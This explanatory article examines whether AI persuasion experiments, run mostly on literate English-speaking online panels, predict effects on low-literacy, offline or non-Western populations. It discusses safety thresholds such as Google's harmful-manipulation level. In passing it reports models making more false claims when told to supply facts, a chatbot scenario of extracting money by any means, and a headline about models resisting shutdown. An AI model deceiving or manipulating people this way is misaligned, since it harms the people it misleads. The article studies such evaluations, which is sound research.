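# Do AI persuasion evaluations generalize beyond literate Western online samples?

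## What AI persuasion tests measure and whom they test

An AI persuasion evaluation is an experiment that measures how much a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changes what people believe or do. Companies and government institutes run these experiments because a model that reliably changes minds could help a charity raise money, but could also help someone run a scam or a covert political campaign.

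Most published results on AI persuasion come from people like a British adult, fluent in English, who earns about £12 an hour for typing to a chatbot about government policy on a computer. It is unclear whether these results predict how a farmer who reads little would respond to a voice message in a local language, heard on a phone between other jobs. The two people differ in country, language, reading skill, medium and reason for paying attention, so if the farmer responded differently, any of these could be the cause.

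Researchers have run few tests of AI persuasion on people like the farmer. They have run more field experiments on misinformation in Asia, Africa and Latin America, but most of those tested ways to protect people from false claims, so they provide only indirect evidence about persuasion.

### How a standard test works

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Researchers mostly use one design to measure how well a model persuades people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) used this design and was then the largest study of its kind.

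The team recruited participants through Prolific, a company that runs an online panel of people, known as crowdworkers, who have signed up to take paid studies. Participants had to be adults in the United Kingdom, be fluent in English, and pass a short writing test before they could continue. Across three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times.

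Each person then received one political issue at random from a set of 707 positions on matters such as healthcare, housing and immigration. People rated their agreement with three statements about their issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box.

The study then randomly assigned participants to groups. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Others talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a predetermined stance. The study also randomized which model each of these people talked to and which of eight approaches it used, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or supplying facts. Another group only read a 200-word message written by a model.

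The typed conversations lasted two to ten turns. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, participants rated the same statements again. In one of the three experiments, the researchers recontacted participants a month later and asked them to rate the statements once more.

Other teams vary the details but still take a rating before and a rating after. Some have the control group chat with an AI about a neutral subject, so that only the content of the conversation differs between groups.

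The tests measure a treatment effect, which is the difference in outcome between people who received the persuasion and comparable people who did not. If the treated group ends at 58 points and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. A control group is needed because ratings can change for other reasons, such as people having just explained their views in writing. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the conversation is the likely cause of any gap between them.

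A treatment effect is easy to confuse with an outcome level, which is how common an outcome is in a group, whatever caused it. Suppose support for a policy is 40 points in one town's control group and 48 among the townspeople who talked to the model. In a second town, the figures are 65 and 73. The levels are higher in the second town, but the treatment effect is 8 points in both. If the second town's figures were 65 and 67 instead, the effects would be 8 and 2. Researchers call such a difference in treatment effects between groups or conditions an interaction. Similarly, a survey may find that people who read little believe more rumours than graduates do, but this difference in levels doesn't show whether a chatbot would change their beliefs more, less or equally.

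External validity is how well a result found in one sample and setting predicts the result in another. Random assignment does not provide it, so an experiment can measure the effect on its own participants very accurately and still predict the effect on other people poorly.

Researchers also distinguish manipulation from other persuasion. Manipulation bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, for example through deception or false urgency. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, contrasts a model that offers facts for a sound healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push a person into a harmful one. The laboratory measures efficacy, which is how often the persuasion succeeds, and propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics at all. Researchers can count tactics in a transcript, but efficacy depends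 on the person being persuaded, so the choice of sample affects it more.

### What the largest tests found

In the 2025 experiments, conversations with the strongest models moved opinion by 8.6 points (an August 2024 version of GPT-4o) to 11.8 points (a March 2025 version). A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues also identified which features of the set-up made the most difference.

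| Change to the set-up | Extra opinion change, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| The later GPT-4o in place of the earlier one | 3.5 |
| An instruction to supply facts, in place of a bare instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| A model trained with ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The third row led to the study's best-known result, that models persuaded most when their replies contained many fact-checkable claims. The researchers had a model count these claims in about 91,000 conversations and checked a sample of its counts against those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight approaches, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The later GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other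 instructions. Across all randomised conditions, the density of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

Raters judged 81% of all claims accurate, but for the later GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to supply facts. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate, but it persuaded no better. With every feature set to maximize persuasion, the team estimated an average shift of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

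These are figures for persuasion in general. They mix fair argument with false claims, and nobody should read them as a measure of manipulation.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared models with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, again from Prolific and fluent in English. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a human or a machine. The models beat ordinary crowdworkers by 8.2 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional fundraisers by 5.9, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition by 4.6. The debaters had picked the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win £1,000. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Measured against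 a control group, the AI raised more than three times as much as the fundraisers.

The most telling experiment in the series held the AI models to roughly the length and speed of elite debaters, who wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds. Without those limits, the models wrote 294 words in under a second. The limits cut the models' claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and the models were then no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the persuasive effect.

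The sample matters to the explanation of the effect as well as to its size. Six turns at 294 words each come to nearly 1,800 words, which the typical participant read and replied to in about 14 minutes. The panel consists of people who can do that. Whether the same number of claims would persuade someone who reads slowly, or not at all, depends on why claims persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell from their expert comparison which of three accounts is right. Each claim may add a little, a larger number may raise the odds of including an argument that suits a particular person, or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The first two accounts require a person to take in the claims, and a weak reader would take in fewer. If the third is right, someone who follows hardly any of them could be persuaded just as much, or more.

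The effects also faded. In September 2026, the team resurveyed participants in the attitude experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still detectable, but the human persuaders' effect was not.

### Who takes part and who does not

AI persuasion studies still usually recruit English-speaking panels. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on whether people learn to discount an AI adviser that gives bad advice. The first three used psychology undergraduates at the researchers' own institution. The fourth used people in the United States who spoke English as a first language, recruited through Prolific because the experiment paired participants live and needed many of them online at once. Convenience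 explains much of the pattern across the field. Exceptions include Google DeepMind's comparison of Britain, the United States and India, and a set of experiments with voters in three countries.

External validity depends on more than who is tested, as the same study illustrates. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked students about physics, logic and probability, and had the AI argue against the answer each student felt least sure of. Confidence moved by 33 points on average, while political studies tend to find shifts of around 10. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but the change in topic and prior certainty coincided with a much larger effect, even though the participants were still literate English speakers.

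Participants in the 2025 experiments were not a representative sample of the British public, so the researchers weighted the data, counting some participants more heavily until the sample matched the census on age, sex and education. The results barely changed, which is good evidence about Britons who resemble somebody in the sample. But weighting cannot correct for the absence of people the writing test screened out. A participant who left school early and passed the test may not represent well a person of the same age and schooling who would have failed it.

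In the expert comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues split their participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological traits, and the AI's lead over human persuaders held up in 45 of the 49 resulting subgroups. The size of the lead varied with participants' initial opinions and with how much they already knew about the issue. It was 7.0 points among those who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. This is a small interaction, and it concerns the gap between AI and human persuaders rather than the AI's own effect. The range of participants also falls well short of including anyone like the farmer, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who would never opt into such conversations may respond differently.

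Many people fall outside that range. Salesian Bulletin's *Literacy Day* (2026) put the number of adults without basic reading and writing skills at 739 million. Even that figure undercounts the people who could not take a persuasion test. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) explains that the usual international statistics count people as literate if they can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life. Someone can do that and still be unable to follow a page of health instructions or 300 words on tax policy. For these tests, low literacy means reading or writing too weakly to handle an ordinary written text unaided, and it must cover many more people than the official count.

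Internet access sets a second limit. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and that 2 billion do not. *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (Wang, 2026) reports from the same statistics that 93% of people in high-income countries are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Worldwide, 82% of people in cities use the internet, compared with 63% in rural areas.

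According to Wang, 57% of people in low-income countries own a mobile phone, well above the share who use the internet. Many people there can therefore take a call or hear a recorded message but have never opened a chatbot. AI persuasion would reach them by voice, if at all. Many others are online but audio-first, which means they get and exchange information mainly by voice, through calls, voice notes, radio or video. They may therefore differ from panel members even though they use the internet.

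### What decisions rest on these tests

Persuasion tests feed into company rules on when a model is safe to release, and Google's rules are the most explicit. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version of 17 April) sets thresholds called critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this can reasonably be expected to result in severe harm. Google labels this threshold exploratory and describes research on the subject as nascent.

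Google first added the category in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that a Google DeepMind representative mentioned a new suite of evaluations for tracking the ability at the time. Those evaluations include experiments with human participants, and King describes them as the foundation for how the company tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, for harmful manipulation. King cautions that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

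If a model crosses a threshold, Google has to develop safeguards, test how well they hold up and write a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must agree before the model goes to outside users. Google also recommends stronger protection against theft of the model. If a model stays below every threshold, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and release. A test that overstates the effect on the wider public would therefore lead to unnecessary safeguards, while one that understates it would let the model through without any of these steps and put the people left out of the test at risk.

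The definition specifies high-stakes contexts but not populations. Readers of the results therefore have to decide whether "substantially" refers to an effect on British panel members, the average user or the most easily persuaded group.

Thresholds of this kind also need absolute numbers. Hackenburg and colleagues argued that their 2025 findings have wider relevance partly because relative effects should generalize better than absolute ones. If facts persuade people more than storytelling does in Britain, the same may well be true elsewhere, even if both work less well there. This argument is reasonable for a developer comparing how persuasive two models are, but less helpful for one deciding whether a model persuades too much.

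Other rules give persuasion different weight. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its Preparedness Framework tracks, leaving it to usage policies and other safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2025 set formal thresholds for biological and similar weapons and for automated AI research, but none for persuasion.

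### How to carry a result over to a population

Simple arithmetic shows how much a result from one group can reveal about everybody. Divide the population into groups. The average effect on the whole is each group's share of the population times the effect in that group, added up:

$$E = \sum_{g} s_g \, e_g$$

Here $s_g$ is the share of people in group $g$, $e_g$ is the treatment effect in that group, and the shares add up to 1.

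Suppose 30% of a country's adults resemble the members of an online panel, and a good experiment shows that a message moves such people 8 points. Nobody has tested the other 70%, but suppose their average effect lies between 0 and 16 points. The national average would then lie between 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 0 = 2.4 points and 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 16 = 13.6 points, so the effect on the country could be small or very large even though the experiment is sound. The 0-to-16 range is itself a judgement. If the message moved some people away from its position, the lower end of the national range would fall below 2.4 points.

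A larger panel study would barely narrow the possible range for the national average. Suppose the panel's estimate of 8 points has a margin of error of one point either way. Eliminating that error would narrow the range by 0.3 points at each end, while the untested group accounts for a spread of 11.2 points. A modest study of people from the untested group would help far more. If researchers tested groups making up a further 40% of the population and found an effect of 5 points, the national average would have to lie between 4.4 and 9.2 points, less than half the earlier spread.

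The formula gives the effect on people who receive the persuasion. Forecasting a campaign's effect also requires multiplying each term by the fraction of that group the campaign reaches. If a text chatbot reaches 90% of the people who resemble the panel and 30% of everybody else, the range narrows to about 2.2 to 5.5 points, because the chatbot doesn't reach most of the untested people. A phone-based system could reach many more of them, which would widen the range again.

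## The view that results carry over to other populations

In the example of a country where only 30% of adults resemble panel members, an 8-point effect on the panel was consistent with a national effect of 2.4 to 13.6 points. Some researchers would narrow that range a good deal because they think people respond to persuasion in much the same way whoever they are, so 8 points is a reasonable estimate for everybody.

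### Persuasion in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock makes the most developed case for this view in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021). Coppock argues that when people from different groups receive the same persuasive information, their opinions shift in the same direction and by similar amounts.

The title refers to lines on a graph, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. The horizontal axis shows what information people receive, from arguments against a policy at one end to arguments for it at the other. The vertical axis shows how many people support the policy. The lines sit at different heights (the outcome levels) because the two groups disagreed before anyone tried to persuade them, but they have the same slope (the treatment effect). For example, arguments for immigration raise support a little among both its opponents and its supporters.

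Coppock argues against the theory of motivated reasoning, which holds that people distort new information to reach the conclusion they prefer. Its most extreme prediction is backlash, where evidence against a belief makes a person hold it more firmly. Coppock finds that the evidence for backlash comes from weak research designs and disappears in stronger ones. In the summary of the published book, Coppock (2022) calls backlash "rare to nonexistent". If that is right, a message that persuades a panel is unlikely to have the opposite effect in an untested population with different starting opinions.

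Coppock's book draws on 23 survey experiments, on subjects such as gun control, free trade and the minimum wage. Coppock notes that the groups studied are subgroups of Americans, and that a claim covering every message from every source would be "far too broad". Coppock also doesn't count group cues, such as learning which party backs a policy, as persuasive information. The thesis therefore covers arguments and evidence, and offers much less guidance on manipulation, such as using a trusted leader's cloned voice to tell people to act at once.

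### Why similar effects would make a skewed sample harmless

Take a population with two groups. Let $p$ be the first group's share of the panel and $s$ its share of the population, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the treatment effects in the two groups. The panel shows an average effect of $p e_1 + (1-p) e_2$, while the true average is $s e_1 + (1-s) e_2$. Subtracting one from the other gives the panel's error:

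$$\text{error} = (p - s)(e_1 - e_2)$$

The term $p - s$ measures how skewed the panel is, and $e_1 - e_2$ measures how differently the groups respond. Suppose graduates make up 60% of a panel but 30% of the country, and a message moves graduates 8 points and everyone else 4. The panel result is 6.4 points and the true average is 5.2, so the panel overstates the effect by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points. If the message moved both groups 8 points, even a panel made up entirely of graduates would give the correct average.

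The error also disappears if $p$ equals $s$, even when the groups respond very differently. For example, if people who enjoy an argument move 12 points and others move 4, but each group makes up half of both the panel and the country, the average is 8 points in both.

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix tried to find out which of these situations holds in practice. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (2018) compares 27 survey experiments on nationally representative samples with repeats on online convenience samples, meaning people who are easy to recruit. Across 101,745 responses, the results matched closely, although the samples differed in obvious ways. The team then compared effects within subgroups and concluded that the results matched because people responded alike, rather than because the panels happened to contain the right mix of people. Their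 later *Errata* lists 16 corrections, none of which alters an estimate.

Which explanation is right matters most when a result is applied to another country. If people respond alike, an American result should hold in Nigeria too, but if a panel merely has the same mix of people as its own country, we can learn little from it about a country with a different mix. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes data from an experiment on climate change in 63 countries, cites research of this kind to defend its use of convenience samples. It limits the claim to effects within countries, which is the most that comparing samples from the same country can support.

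### AI persuasion in three countries

A set of election experiments comes closest to testing AI persuasion across countries. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100. They chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and wrote about it, then exchanged three rounds of typed messages with an AI randomly assigned to argue for one of the candidates.

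The team ran similar experiments with 1,530 people before Canada's 2025 federal election and 2,118 before Poland's presidential election that year. It also ran one with 501 people on a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs. The table gives results for the standard version of the AI. For Massachusetts, it covers only people who started without a strong opinion.

| Vote | People compared | Gap between opposing AIs, in points | 95% confidence interval |
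|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian federal election | 766 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish president | 523 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Massachusetts drug proposal | 193 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

Each gap compares people who talked to an AI arguing for one side with people who talked to an AI arguing for the other, so it is the sum of two effects. In Canada and Poland, each AI moved people about 5 points toward its own side. This is the figure to compare with the 8.6 to 11.8 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in Britain against a control group.

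The AI persuaded people in all three countries, as Coppock's thesis predicts, but the gap was about three and a half times as large in Canada and Poland as in the United States. The confidence intervals don't come close to overlapping, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

Lin and colleagues suspect that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. The Massachusetts result fits this account, since Americans changed their views a lot on a question they had heard less about. If so, the subject matters more than the nationality, and people in the three countries may be as alike as Coppock supposes. But the candidates, electoral system and date also differed between the countries, so the experiments can't separate their effects. A fair test of parallel persuasion would give the same message to people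 in different places.

The AI was persuasive for the same reasons across countries. When the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. This is consistent with the British finding that replies with more factual claims persuade more. Telling the AI not to tailor its arguments to the individual made no significant difference in Poland, and personal information had added little in Britain. The Polish conversations took place in Polish, so the effect doesn't depend on English. Experiments in Hebrew and Japanese are also relevant here.

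### What the reviewers said about generality

The first version of the article covered only the United States. According to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, one referee objected that the sample's political interest and digital literacy might limit how far the results applied. The referee also thought people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments.

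Lin and colleagues added the Canadian and Polish experiments during the review and described them as clear evidence of generalizability. Two other reviewers, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, agreed that the experiments strengthened the article on this point. A fourth reviewer asked why these elections had been chosen, and thought the gap between the American result and the others was a sign that the research design might affect the measurement. In the revised article, Lin and colleagues conceded that panel members who opt into AI studies may show larger effects than other people. They also warned against generalizing from American presidential politics.

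In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) conclude that conversational AI can shape attitudes "across diverse contexts", or at least has the potential to. The three countries studied differ in their parties and voting systems, but all are rich, and nearly all their adults went to school.

To test whether some groups were easier to persuade, the researchers used causal forests, a machine-learning method for finding people with unusually large or small treatment effects. They found no sign that education, gender or race made a difference. Effects were somewhat smaller among older people and those more involved in politics, and larger among those who trusted AI. Panel members could easily differ from everyone else in how much they trust AI, so trust is a possible source of error in applying the results to other populations, even if education is not.

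The absence of a difference by education is weaker evidence than it sounds. The Canadian estimate of 10.0 points has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Comparing the effects in two halves of the sample doubles that margin to about 5 points, because each half has fewer people and the comparison combines the uncertainty of both. The effect could therefore be 12 points among more educated Canadians and 8 among the rest, and an experiment of this size would probably not detect the difference.

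### Misinformation experiments in more countries

Misinformation researchers have covered a wider range of countries. In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Some participants saw a false claim, some saw the claim followed by a fact-check, and a control group saw neither. The fact-checks reduced false belief by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, about 15% of the scale's range. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

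This supports the view that results carry over to other populations. A fact-check counts as persuasion in the broad sense, and it worked on three continents. Porter and Wood also tested two of the fact-checks in all four countries, which comes closer to holding the message constant than the election experiments did. But the fact-checks were short corrections of specific claims, written by people, and they differ from an AI arguing about a policy for ten minutes. The part of the study most like harmful persuasion was the exposure to false claims, which raised false belief by less than 0.07 points, so there is little effect to compare between countries.

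Arechar and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, collected 676,605 judgements of COVID-19 headlines from 34,286 people. Reminding participants to think about accuracy generally improved the quality of the news they were willing to share, as did brief digital literacy tips. These are effects of treatments meant to protect people from misinformation, so they show that a light reminder can work in many places but are little evidence of how far an AI could change minds there. In every country, people who reasoned more analytically were also better at telling true headlines from false ones. This is a pattern in outcome levels, and it doesn't show that analytical people are harder to persuade.

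The persuader's identity could also limit how well a result generalizes, since people abroad may distrust an American chatbot. In *The persuasive power of large language models...*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot over three rounds. They told some participants it was the American "DiscoveryAI" and others it was the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both were GPT-4o, which argued against the participant's initial position on government surveillance or social media.

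Before the conversation, people credited the model labeled Chinese with less goodwill and integrity, but trusted its competence just as much. The label did not detectably change how far their opinions moved. This result supports Coppock's emphasis on information over its source, but it comes from two topics and one country. The researchers varied the model's apparent origin, but the participants were all American, so the study did not test how Kenyans or Indonesians, for example, respond to an American model.

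### How much results vary within the usual samples

Persuasion results differ between experiments even when the participants seem similar. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants, mostly from English-speaking countries, and about 12,000 of them came from Prolific. On average, AI and humans were equally persuasive, but the meta-analysis predates the 2026 experiments in which newer models were more persuasive than expert humans.

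Results varied between the studies, with an $I^2$ of about 76%. This means that an estimated three quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. $I^2$ doesn't measure the size of those differences, and even small ones can produce a high value when studies are large and precise. The variation is also in AI's advantage over human persuaders, not in AI's effect on its own, so some of it may reflect how persuasive the humans were.

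Parallel persuasion could plausibly still hold even though results vary between studies, because the variation may come from the experiments rather than the audiences. Hölbling and colleagues found that the AI model, the style of conversation and the subject together explained about 82% of it. However, they had only 12 results, so a statistical model with several factors would fit well partly by chance, and no single factor was significant on its own. Even if people do respond alike, a developer can't take one figure from a panel and apply it elsewhere, because deploying a chatbot in a new country usually changes the subject and the style of conversation as well as the audience.

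### Who could take part

None of these samples was designed to include people who could not read the questions. In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues recruited about half the participants through Prolific and the rest through Connect, a similar service. All of them had to write about their views before the chat began. Arechar and colleagues used written online surveys, as did Porter and Wood. In the 63-country climate experiment, participants had to read a consent page and then pass a check that they were reading carefully. Such checks improve the data, but they also exclude people who read poorly.

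Liu and colleagues matched their sample to the American population on age, sex and ethnicity, yet 53% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 37% of the public. Only about three participants, less than 1%, had left school without a high-school qualification. Liu and colleagues also excluded 40 participants who failed to recall earlier parts of the experiment. The sample has too few people with little schooling to show whether persuasion works differently on them.

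Adding poorer countries doesn't solve this if the sample is still online. *How does progressivity impact tax morale* surveyed more than 30,000 people in eight developing countries in early 2022. Between 20% and 67% of the population had internet access, depending on the country. Weighting the results to match each country's age and gender profile barely changed them. But weighting can't make up for the absence of everyone who is offline, just as it can't for the people whom the writing test screened out in Britain.

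In the error formula, nearly every sample here has $p = 1$ for people who read comfortably online. The error for a whole country then depends on how many people don't read comfortably online and how differently they respond. The studies in this section don't estimate that difference, because they compare readers only with other readers. Assuming that the pattern continues among people who can't read means extrapolating beyond the data.

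Coppock's thesis may not apply to typed conversations with people who can't follow text on a screen, because it is about how people respond to information they encounter, and they have hardly encountered it. Coppock could accept that such a conversation would barely persuade them and still predict a normal effect if they heard the same arguments in their own language. That is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. For now, among people who read and use the internet, whether in Warsaw or Lagos, there is a fairly strong case that effects run in the same direction and a weaker one that they are similar in size. For other people, similar effects are only a hypothesis, and one result on protecting people from misinformation is a reason not to assume them. In India, Guess and colleagues (2020) found that tips for spotting false news helped an educated online sample but had no detectable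 effect in a largely rural one.

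## The views that current tests understate, overstate or cannot predict effects elsewhere

Standard tests could understate or overstate AI's effect on people who read little, if those people respond differently from panel members. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) divide persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting it. Researchers who suspect that current tests understate the effect elsewhere mostly point to acceptance, because people with fewer ways to check a claim may believe it more readily. Those who suspect an overstatement worry more about reception, because people who read little may not take in a long typed argument. Others doubt that anyone can predict the effect in Kenya or India from results in Britain.

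### The case that tests understate the effect

One view is that current persuasion tests understate effects elsewhere because they recruit the people best equipped to resist. A British panel member who doubts a chatbot's figure on hospital waiting times can draw on years of schooling and past experience of chatbot errors, and can check the figure with a search engine. Someone without these has to go by how the claim sounds, and language models sound confident whether or not they are right.

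Ronzani (2025) makes a version of this argument about false news in *Towards the study of world misinformation*. People who are offline may encounter fewer falsehoods, but they also have fewer ways to verify what they hear, so a false belief can last. Poverty makes this worse because checking a claim takes time and attention that poor people need to get by.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that people form their own theories of what a chatbot is, and that these theories vary between cultures. Someone who thinks it draws on all available knowledge may defer to it, while someone who thinks it speaks for a company may dismiss the same reply. In transcripts from a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories, they found people dismissing it as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything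 as sunshine and rainbows." Researchers running persuasion trials rarely ask participants what they think they are talking to.

Experiments with warnings suggest that people's beliefs about a chatbot affect how much it persuades them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that developers or users can instruct models to persuade, and that models may present information selectively. Opinions moved by about 8.4 points without the warning, and the warning cut that movement by 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable further difference. Similarly, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* that a model persuades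 people less when they see it as politically biased.

The unwarned Americans took the standard kind of test, and a developer would carry their result over to other populations. People elsewhere who have never heard such a warning would therefore not necessarily move about twice as far as the panel. If panel members already talk to a chatbot with little thought for its motives, a newcomer may not be much less wary than they are.

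### An experiment on AI literacy

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more thorough teaching with LLMimic, a tutorial they built that takes about 15 minutes and has people play a language model in training. Players first predict the next word in a text, then answer questions by imitating sample answers, and finally choose between two acceptable replies to earn a higher reward. They also learn how a model comes to repeat stereotypes, invent facts and tailor emotional appeals. The control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

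All 274 participants then talked to a GPT-4o chatbot in one of three situations. One chatbot asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another tried to get money out of people by any means and for no particular cause. The third helped people book a hotel and steered them toward "featured" ones. Participants knew that no real money would change hands.

| Situation | Chatbot succeeded after the video | Chatbot succeeded after LLMimic |
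|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 41 of 54 (76%) | 36 of 52 (69%) |
| Money for no cause | 11 of 34 (32%) | 11 of 42 (26%) |
| Hotel booking | 27 of 45 (60%) | 21 of 47 (45%) |
| All three | 79 of 133 (59%) | 68 of 141 (48%) |

After adjusting for people's backgrounds, Fan and colleagues estimated that the tutorial lowered the odds of successful persuasion by 42% (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%), so the true reduction could be very small. The tutorial also seems to have made people more resistant in general, since fewer agreed to give to a real charity. But those who did pay pledged more to the charity, and less to the chatbot with no cause, than payers in the control group.

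This result supports the understatement view less than it might seem to. The tutorial raised people's scores on a questionnaire about their AI knowledge, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade. Neither education nor experience with AI predicted who was persuaded. People who often negotiated or sold things at work were, if anything, easier to persuade.

But these null results are weak evidence about people like the farmer. Only two of the 274 participants had not finished high school, and only two had never used a language model. About three quarters used one more than once a week. All were English-speaking Americans recruited through Prolific. The study also opened with what amounted to a reading test. Partway through, a paragraph of instructions told people to answer "three" to an unrelated question and add three for the next. Of the 469 people who started, 156 failed the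 opening checks or dropped out, and most people who struggle to read would have been among them.

The experiment also casts doubt on a cheap way to fill the gap, which is to have a second AI play the person being persuaded. For the scenario with no cause, which OpenAI devised, the company reported that GPT-4o succeeded up to 57% of the time when an AI played the target. The rate among people in the control group was 32%. If simulated targets are this far off for Americans on Prolific, there is little reason to trust them as substitutes for people about whom models have much less data.

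In the comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This counts against the proposed mechanism, because if literate British adults hardly notice falsehoods during a conversation, their schooling may give them little protection that other people lack. They could still look things up afterwards, which would show in how long the effect lasts.

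A fair test would play the same spoken argument to people with a lot of schooling and people with very little, each in their own language. If both groups changed their views by the same amount, it would be hard to argue that tests on educated people understate the effect on everyone else.

### The case that tests overstate the effect

The opposing view is that current tests overstate effects elsewhere. A typical participant in the British expert comparison read nearly 1,800 words. A slow reader might give up after the first reply, and someone who cannot read would get nothing from any of the replies. A model may also argue less well in a language with little training text. Researchers pay panel members to keep going, while people in everyday use can stop. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot insert its arguments into Americans' ordinary conversations for eight weeks, it had about a tenth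 of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested an AI held to human length and speed, which gives a rough idea of how much weak reading might reduce persuasion. It made about a third as many claims as the unrestricted AI but still moved people about 10 points instead of 14, or roughly 70% as far. If weak readers respond to the claims they take in as these participants responded to a shorter list, the panel figure would be too high for them, but not extremely so. That assumption is generous, because a short message is easy to read, while a long one that a person only half understands may just be tiring.

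Trust could also reduce the effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American policy institute, interviewed 54 experts with long experience of 29 countries in Asia, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. One described church leaders in Kenya as powerful sources of information in their communities. Another said that in some indigenous groups in Brazil, one person takes a phone to the city, downloads voice messages and brings them back for everyone to hear together. In such a group, a listener who doubts a message can say so, and a respected elder may settle the matter. The experts also warned against assuming that people believe whatever they hear. Gregory Gondwe, a researcher who grew up in Zambia, recalled people following the news for fun without letting it shape their understanding of the world.

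These observations come from well-placed people, but nobody has measured how much such habits would weaken an AI's arguments. They also tell us more about how AI compares with other persuaders than about how much AI itself can change people's views. Participants in the British experiments did not know their persuaders, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people know and trust. Even if a Kenyan pastor is more persuasive than a chatbot, the chatbot could still move people 8 points on a subject the pastor never mentions. Ronzani notes that local leaders can amplify falsehoods as well as debunk them, so a chatbot that convinced the pastor might also reach the congregation.

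The case that current tests overstate persuasion elsewhere would be much weaker if people who read little changed their opinions as much as panel members after hearing the same arguments. For them, the panel estimate would then be too high for typed chatbots but about right for spoken ones.

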